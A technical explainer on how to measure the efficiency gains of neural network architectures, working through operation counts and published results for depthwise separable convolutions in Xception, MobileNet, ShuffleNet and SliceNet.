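# Measuring Efficiency Gains from Neural Network Architectures: The Case of Depthwise Separable Convolutions

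## What it means for a capability to become cheaper

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, and its architecture determines how it combines those numbers with its input. Architectures differ in efficiency, so two networks can classify photographs or translate sentences equally well while one does a fraction of the other's arithmetic. Many research papers present an architecture as more efficient than its predecessors, but fewer try to measure how large such savings are and how fast they accumulate.

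Some savings come from a single component, the depthwise separable convolution, which replaces a standard convolution and needs less computation. François Chollet built the image classifier Xception from it in 2016, and another Google team used it in the MobileNets, a set of small classifiers for phones. Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet (2017), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation*, then used it in a translation model named SliceNet. They described their result as another point on a "significant trendline" that began with the two image models, and claimed that replacing the standard convolutions in any convolutional model makes it smaller, reduces the computation needed to run it and improves its results by a few percentage points.

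Replacing standard convolutions with depthwise separable ones could save resources in many models without starting a trend of yearly savings. If the replacement always saves the same factor, a designer can make that saving only once per model, and the resources needed for a given performance then stay the same until somebody finds another improvement. Evidence for a trend over time has to measure resource use in one unit, hold performance to one fixed standard, cover designs from several different years, and separate the effect of design from that of bigger networks, more data and better training.

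### Networks, convolutions and scores

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained network on new input, with its parameters fixed.

A network consists of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. A colour photograph enters as a grid of pixels with three channels, for red, green and blue. Later layers produce hundreds of channels, each a grid that records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position. A standard convolution computes each output channel by sliding a filter, a small block of parameters that often covers three by three positions, over the grid. At each stop, the computer multiplies the numbers beneath the filter, in all channels,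 by the filter's parameters and adds up the products. A depthwise separable convolution splits this work into a depthwise convolution, which runs one filter over each channel separately, and a pointwise convolution, which then mixes the channels at each position. For text, the filter slides along a row of words or word fragments instead of a grid of pixels.

Most of the evidence on image networks comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network scores the correct category highest. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring.

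The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

### Four costs that can fall

The number of parameters is the easiest measure to look up, and it largely determines how much memory the finished network takes. Inference compute, the number of operations for one input, has to be counted separately because a network can use the same parameter many times. For example, a 3 × 3 filter over a three-channel photograph has 27 parameters. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it is applied at about 50,000 positions, which takes about 1.35 million multiplications. Doubling the photograph's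 height and width quadruples the number of multiplications but doesn't change the number of parameters.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, give a more extreme case. They varied the patch size in ViT-Base, an image network that cuts a photograph into square patches before processing it. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the network had 86.5 million parameters and used 78.54 billion operations per image. With patches of 64 × 64 pixels, it had more parameters, 95.3 million, but used 0.93 billion operations per image, about 84 times fewer.

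Papers also differ in how they count arithmetic. A mult-add is one multiplication and one addition. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, so a mult-add is two FLOPs, but many papers count mult-adds and label them FLOPs. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives the example of the simplest building block of a network, the dot product of two lists of n numbers. It takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, which is 2n − 1 FLOPs on a strict count but n if mult-adds are counted as FLOPs. Comparing one paper's mult-adds with another's FLOPs can therefore show a twofold saving that does not exist. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of efficient training methods, points out that there is no formal, universal definition of a FLOP.

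Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a network, roughly the operations per example times the number of examples times the number of passes through them. A design that halves the operations per image but needs twice as many passes reduces the compute needed for inference but not for training. Whether inference or training compute matters more depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dehghani and colleagues cite industry estimates from 2019 that inference made up 80 to 90% of machine-learning work. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose to measure training compute because they were more interested in which systems people can produce at all than in the compute needed to run them.

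Time and money depend on the machine as well as the network. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the common trick of replacing a large table of parameters with the product of smaller ones can cut a network's FLOPs by 75% and still make it slower on a graphics processor, whose software handles one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. Dollar cost depends on even more factors. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet had fallen tenfold in about four years. Entrants in a public contest, DawnBench, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same score 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in under a year. The dollar figure reflects newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of the hardware, along with any improvement in the networks.

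### Equal size, equal design or equal accuracy

Researchers comparing two architectures have to hold something constant. They can give both networks the same number of parameters or the same amount of compute and compare their accuracy. They can keep the overall design, including the number of layers and channels, replace one component, and compare the parameters and compute each version uses. Or they can set a target accuracy and measure the parameters or compute each architecture needs to reach it.

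An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that researchers train an old and a new design at several sizes, on the same data and with the same methods, and obtain these accuracies:

| Compute (units) | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 71% |
| 2 | 66% | 75% |
| 4 | 71% | 78% |
| 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 16 | 78% | 81% |

At equal size, the new design is 11 points more accurate in the top row and 3 points more accurate in the bottom row. The efficiency gain is the same in every row, but accuracy climbs more slowly as networks grow, so each additional point takes more compute at high accuracy than at low accuracy. Points from different tests are even harder to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how ten points on a mathematics test should compare with ten points on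 a multiple-choice knowledge test, or with a 10% fall in perplexity. They conclude that the gains need a common unit.

Shrinking a model to match another's compute can also make the comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison in which researchers shrank the language model BERT until its compute equalled that of Perceiver IO, a newer design. This left BERT with 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers.

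Suppose an engineer takes the old network, which uses 8 units of compute and reaches 75% accuracy, and replaces the old layer throughout with one that needs less compute. The modified network uses 1 unit and reaches 71%. Compute falls by a factor of eight, but only part of that saving comes from the new layer, because the table shows that a smaller network of the old design also reaches 71%, with 4 units. Shrinking the old network would have saved a factor of two, so the new layer accounts for the remaining factor of four.

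Comparing the designs at equal accuracy gives that factor directly. To reach 71% accuracy, the old design needs 4 units of compute and the new one needs 1. The figures are 8 and 2 at 75%, and 16 and 4 at 78%. Only this comparison supports the phrase "four times cheaper", because it alone divides one amount of compute by another with accuracy held equal. It has become the standard convention. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls an architecture two times better than another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a more efficient model in the same way, for training or inference compute.

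The table also shows how an old design can be mistaken for a better one. Suppose a team publishes the old design at 2 units, with 66% accuracy, and three years later another team publishes a network under a new name at 16 units, with 78% accuracy. The record has risen by 12 points. If the later network is the old design with more channels, the entire rise came from using eight times as many units, and reaching 66% still takes 2 units.

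Better training can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an improved training method raises the old design's score at 8 units from 75% to 78%, which used to take 16 units. The method alone has halved the units needed to reach 78%. Anyone who compares a new architecture trained with this method to the old design's published score will attribute that factor of two to the architecture. Training has had a large effect on real networks too. Ho and colleagues report that when Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, keeping its size but modernising the training, its error rate fell by 60%.

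### Compute-equivalent gain and halving time

The compute-equivalent gain is the compute an old method needs divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same accuracy. In the table, it is 4. The corresponding measure for a whole field is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls.

Davidson and colleagues introduced compute-equivalent gain to measure improvements made after training, such as teaching a language model to use a calculator. They first measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement. They then measure performance with the improvement at the same C, and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match that second score. The gain is C′/C. The baseline model must use its compute as efficiently as possible, because a badly trained one would need a larger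 C′, which would overstate the gain.

Researchers rarely have the full curve, so they often settle for a lower bound. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that uses tools such as a search engine, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute, so the gain from tools on those tests is more than twentyfold. They add that a fivefold gain on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to help on many tasks.

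In the invented table the gain is 4 at every accuracy level, but real gains can vary with accuracy. A new design might need half the old compute to reach 66% and an eighth of it to reach 78%, so no single number would describe the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. The gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C. This complicates any search for a trend, because if laboratories train larger networks every year, the measured gain of this design over its predecessor rises from 2 to 8 without any further invention.

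The measured gain also depends on the target accuracy. Old designs can easily reach a low target with somewhat more compute, so the gain looks small. If the target is very high, an old design may be unable to reach it with any amount of compute, and the gain then has no upper limit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, estimate that the measured pace of progress on ImageNet can differ by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one.

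To turn a gain into a pace, researchers use the halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. It is the same as the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. If compute falls at a constant rate, then

halving time = period × ln 2 / ln(gain)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the new design in the table came three years after the old one, the halving time is 36 × 0.693 / 1.386, or 18 months. This agrees with common sense, since a factor of four is two halvings.

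Halving times are comparable only when they refer to the same quantity. Hernandez and Brown's main result is that the training compute needed for a fixed ImageNet score fell 44-fold over seven years, which implies a halving time of a little over 15 months (they report 16). The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, reports that the price of running a language model at the level of GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, a halving time of about 3 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites both figures and warns against comparing them directly, because one concerns algorithms for a fixed vision task and the other concerns the cost of using an application.

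Researchers tracked algorithms in this way before deep learning. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied fields including chess programs and solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. She judged the gains from better algorithms to be roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware, but cautioned that well-documented fields may be the ones that progressed fastest. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) separated the two causes by experiment and found that modern solvers on 20-year-old computers did at least as well as 20-year-old solvers on modern computers.

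The cleanest measurement comes from integer programming, the search for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on the same 1,892 problems and on identical machines, and found a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. Releases of a later solver, Gurobi, added a factor of 16.2. Together, these gains come to a factor of about 470,000 between 1991 and 2012, a halving time of about 13 months. Bixby ran the company that sells Gurobi and had a reason to show large gains, as Hernandez and Brown note, though the method is hard to fault. Progress was uneven. One release in 1998 brought a more than tenfold speedup because its developers implemented about thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had not used. The halving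 time depends only on the total gain and the length of the period, so it would be the same 13 months whether progress was steady or came in a few large jumps.

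## Counting operations: why a depthwise separable convolution costs less

A layer's dimensions determine how much arithmetic it requires, so a designer can calculate what a new layer saves before training anything. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), which introduced classifiers for phones, gives the short calculation for the depthwise separable convolution.

### The cost of one layer

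Suppose a layer receives M channels, each a grid of F × F numbers, and produces N channels of the same size. In a standard convolution, each output channel has its own filter of k × k × M parameters, and each number in that channel takes one mult-add per parameter. There are F × F positions and N output channels, so the whole layer costs

k × k × M × N × F × F mult-adds.

A depthwise convolution has a single k × k filter for each input channel. Every number it produces takes k × k mult-adds, and it produces M channels of F × F numbers, which comes to k × k × M × F × F. The pointwise convolution then computes each output channel, at each position, as a weighted sum of the M numbers at that position. This adds M × N × F × F mult-adds. Dividing the cost of the two steps by the cost of the standard convolution gives

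(k²MF² + MNF²) / (k²MNF²) = 1/N + 1/k²

A standard convolution filters each input channel N times, once for each output channel. A depthwise separable convolution uses fewer operations because it filters each input channel only once and reuses the result for all N output channels.

Howard and colleagues apply the formula to a layer inside MobileNet with 3 × 3 filters, 512 channels in and out, and a grid of 14 × 14 positions. Multiplied out in full, the numbers are:

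| | Mult-adds | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | 462,422,016 | 2,359,296 |
| Depthwise step | 903,168 | 4,608 |
| Pointwise step | 51,380,224 | 262,144 |
| Both steps together | 52,283,392 | 266,752 |

The depthwise separable convolution reduces the mult-adds from 462 million to 52.3 million and the parameters from 2.36 million to 0.27 million. Both fall by the same factor, 8.8, because both kinds of layer use each parameter once at each of the 196 positions.

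*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) puts the saving from 3 × 3 filters at 8 to 9 times. The saving is the inverse of the ratio, k²N/(k² + N), which is always less than k², or 9 in this case. It reaches 8 only when the layer has at least 72 output channels. MobileNet's first separable layer has 64 output channels and saves a factor of 7.9, while its last has 1,024 and saves a factor of 8.9. The number of input channels and the grid size cancel, so neither affects the saving.

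### Wide windows over text

In a translation model, a filter covers k neighbouring words or word fragments. With c channels in and out, a standard convolution has k·c² parameters and a depthwise separable one has k·c + c², and the same expressions give the mult-adds per position. Kaiser and colleagues describe 1,000 channels or more as common. With c = 1,000 and k = 3, the count falls from 3,000,000 to 1,003,000, a factor of just under 3. For a 3 × 3 image filter, the factor is almost three times as large because the filter covers nine positions instead of three. With k = 31, the count falls from 31,000,000 to 1,031,000, a factor of about 30.

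That thirtyfold saving is relative to a very large layer, whereas the baseline that Kaiser and colleagues modelled on ByteNet had filters only three positions wide. For a designer, it is more useful to compare narrow and wide filters within the same type of layer. Widening the filters from 3 to 31 positions adds 28 million parameters to the standard layer but only 28,000 (2.8%) to the separable one.

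Translation benefits from wide filters because words that depend on each other can be far apart. ByteNet and the audio network WaveNet reached distant positions through dilation, which spreads out a filter's points and skips the positions between them. A three-point filter with a spacing of eight spans 17 positions but reads only three. When the spacings in stacked layers share a common divisor, the layers also cover some positions less thoroughly than others. Widening a separable filter adds few parameters, so Kaiser and colleagues could use wider filters instead of dilation. Changing the widths of four layers from 3 each to 3, 7, 15 and 31 raised the parameter count from 112 million to 113 million, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers.

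Enlarging depthwise filters also adds relatively little computation in image networks. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2022) enlarged a network's depthwise filters from 3 × 3 to sizes between 13 × 13 and 31 × 31. This increased the network's operations by 18.6% and its parameters by 10.4%. A 31 × 31 filter covers 961 positions instead of 9, so going from 3 × 3 to 31 × 31 in a standard convolution would have multiplied the layer's operations by more than 100.

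Some published counts leave out the pointwise step, which makes the saving look far larger than it is. For 1,024 channels and a kernel width of 7, *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019) gives 7,340,032 parameters for a standard convolution and 7,168 for a depthwise separable one, a factor of 1,024. The smaller number covers only the depthwise step. A pointwise convolution over 1,024 channels adds 1,048,576 parameters, which reduces the saving to a factor of about 7.

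### Where the remaining cost sits

In the MobileNet layer worked out above, the pointwise step accounts for 98% of the remaining mult-adds. Across the whole network, Howard and colleagues count 94.86% of mult-adds in pointwise convolutions and 3.06% in depthwise ones. Eliminating the depthwise operations entirely would therefore save only 3%, whereas halving the pointwise operations would save 47%. This is why Howard and colleagues see little to gain from splitting the spatial filters further.

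Later designers have therefore worked on the pointwise convolutions. In *PROM*, Meiner, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) estimate from operation counts that the pointwise convolutions use 90.0% of MobileNetV2's energy and the depthwise convolutions 9.5%. They restrict the pointwise parameters to −1, 0 and 1, which turns the multiplications into additions, and keep more precise numbers in the depthwise filters, which use much less energy.

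Because of this imbalance, the swap also saves less in a network that already has many pointwise convolutions. ResNet, a widely used family of image networks, has blocks in which a pointwise convolution reduces c channels to m, a 3 × 3 standard convolution works on those m channels, and another pointwise convolution restores c. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the cost of such a block as 2cm + 9m² mult-adds per position. With c = 240 and m = 60, that is 28,800 for the pointwise convolutions and 32,400 for the 3 × 3 one. Replacing the 3 × 3 convolution with a depthwise one reduces the 32,400 to 540, a factor of 60, but the cost of the whole block falls only from 61,200 to 29,340, a factor of 2.1.

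Zhang and colleagues reduced the remaining operations with grouped convolutions. A grouped convolution divides the channels into g equal groups and processes each group separately. Each output channel then depends on only 1/g of the input channels, so the number of mult-adds falls by a factor of g. Grouping both pointwise convolutions reduces the block to 2cm/g + 9m mult-adds per position. With three groups, this is 10,140, one-sixth of the original block's count.

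Kaiser and colleagues considered grouping in either of the two steps. Their sub-separable convolution groups the spatial step: each group of channels gets a standard convolution of its own, and a pointwise convolution over all channels follows. Their super-separable convolution also groups the pointwise step, by splitting the channels into g groups and applying a complete depthwise separable convolution to each. Each group has c/g channels, so its pointwise step has (c/g)² parameters, and the g groups together have c²/g. For 1,000 channels the counts are:

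| Convolution | Parameters | k = 3 | k = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | k·c² | 3,000,000 | 31,000,000 |
| Sub-separable, 10 groups | k·c²/g + c² | 1,300,000 | 4,100,000 |
| Depthwise separable | k·c + c² | 1,003,000 | 1,031,000 |
| Super-separable, 2 groups | k·c + c²/g | 503,000 | 531,000 |

If the pointwise step uses the same groups in every layer, information never crosses between groups, and the network splits into several narrower networks. Kaiser and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two groups and three. With six channels, a layer with two groups lets channel 1 influence channels 1 to 3. The next layer, with three groups, combines channel 3 with channel 4, and the layer after that, with two groups again, spreads the information to all six. Zhang and colleagues instead shuffle the channels between layers, so that each new group receives some channels from every old one.

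MobileNetV2 keeps the pointwise convolutions ungrouped but limits the number of channels they connect. Sandler and colleagues describe a block that takes in 64 channels, expands them to 384 for the depthwise step and reduces the result to 128. By their formula, the block needs 77,184 mult-adds per position, including 3,456 for the depthwise step. Replacing that step with a standard 3 × 3 convolution over 384 channels would raise its count to 1.3 million.

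### Learning space and channels separately

A layer that uses fewer operations is useful only if it can still learn what the network needs. The case for separation began with Laurent Sifre, who developed the layer as an intern at Google Brain in 2013. Sifre was writing a doctoral thesis on image recognition with mathematically designed filters, some of which handled position and rotation in separate steps. *Rigid-Motion Scattering For Image Classification* (Sifre, 2014) reports that many trained filters in Google's networks were highly redundant. Within the filter for one output channel, the spatial patterns for different input channels were very similar, so the network stored nearly the same pattern many times.

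Sifre's layer applies K spatial filters to each input channel, then combines the results with a pointwise step. It has K·M·(k² + N) parameters, against k²·M·N for a standard convolution. The second layer of an ImageNet network had 5 × 5 filters, 96 input channels and 256 output channels, and using K = 4 reduced its parameters from about 614,000 to 108,000. Sifre found that replacing standard layers in this network let it reach the same or slightly better accuracy in 20% fewer training steps. In the thesis, Sifre calls these experiments preliminary and gives no accuracy figures for them.

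The programme of ICLR (2014), a machine-learning conference, lists an invited talk by Google's Vincent Vanhoucke. According to Chollet (2016), in *Xception*, this talk first made Sifre's work public. Chollet came to the same layer from Inception, an earlier family of Google image networks. An Inception module uses pointwise convolutions to divide the data into three or four segments with fewer channels, then runs ordinary spatial filters within each segment. The design assumes that patterns across channels and patterns across space are independent enough that a network learns them better in separate steps. Xception makes the stronger assumption that a network can separate the two completely.

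Chollet places these layers on a spectrum according to how many segments the spatial step divides the channels into. A standard convolution has one segment, Inception modules have three or four, and a depthwise separable convolution has one per channel. Chollet sees no reason to think that full separation is the best point and leaves the points in between for others to test.

Full separation restricts what a layer can compute. Suppose vertical edges in one input channel are useful for one output channel, and round spots in the same input channel are useful for another. A standard convolution can learn a filter for each pattern, but a depthwise separable convolution with K = 1 applies only one filter to that input channel, and each output channel can only scale the result or reverse its sign.

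*Network Decoupling* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves that any standard convolution equals a sum of at most k² depthwise separable ones. A k × k pattern is a list of k² numbers, so k² basic patterns are enough to build every pattern that a standard convolution applies to one input channel. The number of terms in the sum corresponds to Sifre's K. Replacing a standard convolution that has 3 × 3 filters with a single depthwise separable one keeps one term out of a possible nine. Keeping T terms reduces the number of operations by a factor of about k²/T.

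Guo and colleagues then examined VGG16, an older image classifier made of standard 3 × 3 convolutions. In all but one of its layers, the four largest terms accounted for over 90% of the sum of the squared parameters. But keeping four terms reduces the number of operations by a factor of only 2.25. When they converted the trained network without retraining it, reducing its operations from 15.35 to 8.61 billion lowered top-1 accuracy by 1.55 points. A fourfold reduction lowered it by more than 50%, though a few more passes of training could recover the loss. This suggests that standard training does not produce separable filters, but that a network can adapt to them if it is trained under that restriction. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about what networks can learn than as a description of standard networks.

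Haase and Amthor (2020), in *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions*, measured the redundancy that Sifre had noticed. In three trained image networks, a single spatial pattern per output channel, scaled differently for each input channel, explained about 50% of the variation within a filter on average. They also found that Sifre's layer does not fit his reasoning. If the patterns within one output channel's filter are alike, the layer should store one pattern per output channel, which requires the pointwise step to come first, but Sifre's layer stores its patterns per input channel. Chollet had considered the order unimportant because the two steps alternate in a deep stack. Haase and Amthor agree about the middle of the network but argue that the order matters at the start, where each of the first depthwise filters can draw on only one channel.

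More recent evidence suggests that the spatial step needs little learning. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, fixed the spatial filters of several networks at random values and trained the channel mixing. These networks came close to the accuracy of fully trained ones, including on ImageNet, while networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. The spatial step is still necessary, because networks without any spatial mixing failed. The ResNets in these experiments had nine spatial filters per input channel, which cancels the reduction in operations. ConvMixer, which was already separable, showed the same pattern of results.

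### Equal counts, different accuracy

The ratio 1/N + 1/k² is exact, but it is the same whether a layer's weights are trained or random, so it can't show whether the depthwise separable layer works as well as the standard one. Zhang and colleagues built five networks from different kinds of block, adjusted the number of channels until each needed about 140 million mult-adds, and trained them all with the same settings. The networks' error rates on ImageNet ranged from 32.4% for ShuffleNet to 50.7% for standard convolutions. A network with depthwise convolutions and ungrouped pointwise convolutions had an error rate of 33.6%.

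Networks can differ in accuracy even when their layers have identical counts. When a layer has as many input channels as output channels, putting the pointwise step first changes neither the parameters nor the mult-adds. Haase and Amthor redesigned the layers of MobileNets and similar networks, partly by reversing the steps in this way, and trained the original and redesigned networks with the same procedure. On datasets of closely related categories, the redesigned layers raised accuracy by up to 13.7 percentage points without making the networks more complex.

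## Swapping the layer in image models: Xception, MobileNet and their successors

Researchers at Google measured how depthwise separable convolutions affect the accuracy of image classifiers in two studies. Chollet tested whether a network built with them could be more accurate than an existing network with about as many parameters. Howard and colleagues changed the layer within a fixed design to see whether it reduced computation.

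### Xception: equal parameters

Chollet compared Xception with Inception V3, which is nearly the same size. Xception has 22.9 million parameters and Inception V3 has 23.6 million. On ImageNet, Xception reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.790 and Inception V3 reached 0.782.

The gain was larger on JFT, an internal Google collection of 350 million images with labels from 17,000 categories. Chollet tested the networks on 14,000 separate images and scored them by how high they ranked the correct labels. Xception scored 6.78 and Inception V3 scored 6.50, a relative gain of 4.3%. Without two extra layers at the end of each network, the scores were 6.70 and 6.36, a gain of 5.3%. Full training would have taken more than three months, but Chollet stopped these runs after about one, so the scores compare partly trained networks.

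The training conditions were not quite equal. Chollet used optimiser settings tuned for Inception V3, which probably held Xception back, especially on ImageNet. But each network had its own weight decay, which limits overfitting by pulling the parameters towards zero. Inception V3 kept its carefully tuned rate of 0.00004, which Chollet found worked badly for Xception. He chose 0.00001 for Xception without an extensive search. He also left out an optional part of Inception V3 that adds regularisation during training. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, list Inception V3 at 78.8%, which would shrink the ImageNet gap from 0.8 points to 0.2.

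Unlike Inception V3, Xception also has residual connections, shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Xception became much less accurate on ImageNet when Chollet removed them. However, he also reports, without giving figures, that stacks of depthwise separable convolutions without shortcuts beat Inception V3 on JFT at equal parameter count. This suggests that the layer accounts for at least part of Xception's advantage.

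Chollet concluded that Xception uses its parameters more efficiently than Inception V3, and the experiment supports this. The experiment does not show that Xception needs less compute, because networks with the same number of parameters can do different amounts of arithmetic. Tan and Le count 8.4 billion mult-adds per image for Xception and 5.7 billion for Inception V3, so Xception does 47% more arithmetic. On average, it uses each parameter about 370 times per image, compared with about 240 times for Inception V3. An enlarged Inception network with 8.4 billion mult-adds might have been just as accurate, but Chollet did not train one.

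### MobileNet: the same design with a different layer

Howard and colleagues trained two versions of MobileNet, one with standard convolutions and one with depthwise separable ones:

| MobileNet version | ImageNet top-1 | Mult-adds (millions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutions | 71.7% | 4,866 | 29.3 |
| Depthwise separable convolutions | 70.6% | 569 | 4.2 |

The swap reduced the mult-adds by a factor of 8.6 and the parameters by a factor of 7.0. The parameters fell less because about a million of them are in the final classification layer, which the swap does not affect.

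The factor of 8.6 overstates the efficiency gain because accuracy also fell, by 1.1 points. Howard and colleagues give no figure for equal accuracy, but they also trained narrower MobileNets, with fewer channels in every layer. These results show roughly how much compute a point of accuracy costs:

| Width | ImageNet top-1 | Mult-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70.6% | 569 |
| 0.75 | 68.4% | 325 |
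| 0.5 | 63.7% | 149 |
| 0.25 | 50.6% | 41 |

Going from 325 to 569 million mult-adds, a factor of 1.75, raises accuracy by 2.2 points. If accuracy keeps rising at the same rate per doubling above 569 million, another 1.1 points, half that gain, should take about 1.3 times as much compute (the square root of 1.75). A wider MobileNet would then reach 71.7% with about 750 million mult-adds, and the saving at equal accuracy would be 4,866 / 750, or roughly 6.5 times. This is a rough estimate, not a result that Howard and colleagues published.

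That assumption is probably a little generous. Each doubling of compute adds about 7 points of accuracy at the bottom of the table, 4 in the middle and 2.7 at the top. Tan and Le later doubled MobileNet's width and reached 74.2% with 2.2 billion mult-adds, a gain of only about 1.8 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, the swap saves a factor of 5.7 in compute. Howard and colleagues gained 1.5 points for 1.36 times the compute by raising the input image from 192 to 224 pixels a side, and at that rate the factor is 6.8.

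The 1.1-point gap is uncertain because Howard and colleagues give one accuracy figure per version and no margin of error. If the true gap were half a point smaller or larger, the estimate of 6.5 would become 7.3 or 5.7. The researchers also trained all their ImageNet models with the same settings, using less regularisation than is usual for large networks because small ones overfit less. The version with standard convolutions has seven times as many parameters, so stronger regularisation might have raised its accuracy, which would make the saving smaller.

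### How much of the gap to VGG16 comes from the layer

MobileNet is nearly as accurate as the older VGG16 and needs 27 times fewer mult-adds. The MobileNet with standard convolutions makes it possible to divide this gap into two steps:

| Change | Mult-adds (millions) | Saving | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 to MobileNet with standard convolutions | 15,300 to 4,866 | 3.1× | +0.2 points |
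| Standard to depthwise separable convolutions | 4,866 to 569 | 8.6× | −1.1 points |
| Both changes together | 15,300 to 569 | 27× | −0.9 points |

The factor of 3.1 covers the rest of the design, such as the number of layers, their widths and how quickly the grid shrinks. It also includes any benefit from newer training methods, because VGG16's 71.5% comes from its earlier training. Crediting the whole 27-fold gap to depthwise separable convolutions therefore overstates their effect about threefold. Correcting for the small differences in accuracy, at the rate from the width table, changes the two factors to about 3.3 and 6.5, or 21 in total.

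### The loss of accuracy depends on the task

Howard and colleagues also used MobileNet in place of larger networks on other tasks. One was object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which a system has to find and name the objects. They used MobileNet as the base of two detection systems, SSD and Faster R-CNN, each of which can be built on various image classifiers. Another task was that of PlaNet, which estimates where on Earth a photograph was taken by choosing among the cells of a grid.

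| Task | Older network | Its score | MobileNet's score | Saving in mult-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | VGG16 | 71.5% | 70.6% | 27× |
| Dog breeds, top-1 | Inception V3 | 84% | 83.3% | 9× |
| COCO with SSD, 300 pixels | VGG | 21.1% | 19.3% | 29× |
| COCO with Faster R-CNN, 300 pixels | VGG | 22.9% | 16.4% | 2.6× |
| COCO with Faster R-CNN, 600 pixels | VGG | 25.7% | 19.8% | 4.9× |
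| PlaNet, within 750 km | Inception V3 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 10× |
| PlaNet, within 200 km | Inception V3 | 51.1% | 45.2% | 10× |
| PlaNet, within 25 km | Inception V3 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 10× |

MobileNet trails VGG by less than a point on ImageNet but by about 6 points on COCO when each is used in Faster R-CNN. The reduction in computation is also much smaller in the detector, because most of the arithmetic happens outside the classifier. MobileNet needs about 1 billion mult-adds to process a 300-pixel image once, but the full detector uses 25.2 billion, much of it to examine 300 candidate boxes per image.

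PlaNet's results are less regular. The MobileNet version loses 5.9 points at 200 km and nothing at 25 km, and it is slightly better than the original at 2,500 km and 1 km. Because the differences change direction, they may partly be noise.

MobileNet scored 88.7% on face attributes, such as whether a person is smiling, compared with 86.9% for the network it replaced. A version with a quarter of the channels scored 87.2% and used 45 million mult-adds instead of the original network's 1,600 million. But Howard and colleagues trained these MobileNets by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so part of the improvement may come from the training method.

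None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the depthwise separable layer, because only the ImageNet experiment included a MobileNet with standard convolutions. But they show that an efficiency gain measured on ImageNet may not carry over to another task.

### Improving networks that already use the layer

Once a network uses the layer throughout, further savings have to come from the arrangement of the layers, from their sizes and from training.

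In MobileNetV2, Sandler and colleagues inverted the ResNet block, whose 3 × 3 convolution works on fewer channels than the layers around it. The depthwise step instead works on more channels, usually six times as many as enter the block, and the shortcuts connect the narrow layers on either side.

They also removed a non-linear step at the end of each block. Networks usually follow a convolution with a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer has many channels, other channels can preserve the information this erases, but in a narrow layer it may disappear. Sandler and colleagues found that restoring the function at the end of the block lowered performance by several per cent. Chollet had similarly found that Xception learned faster and became more accurate without a non-linear step between the depthwise and pointwise convolutions.

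MobileNetV2 reached 72.0% on ImageNet with 300 million mult-adds. The original MobileNet needed almost twice as many to reach 70.6%, so the gain is at least 1.9-fold. If accuracy kept rising with compute at the rate in the width table, the original design would need about 810 million mult-adds to reach 72.0%, which would make the gain about 2.7-fold. ShuffleNet, which uses grouped pointwise convolutions, did almost as well, with 71.5% at 292 million mult-adds according to Sandler and colleagues.

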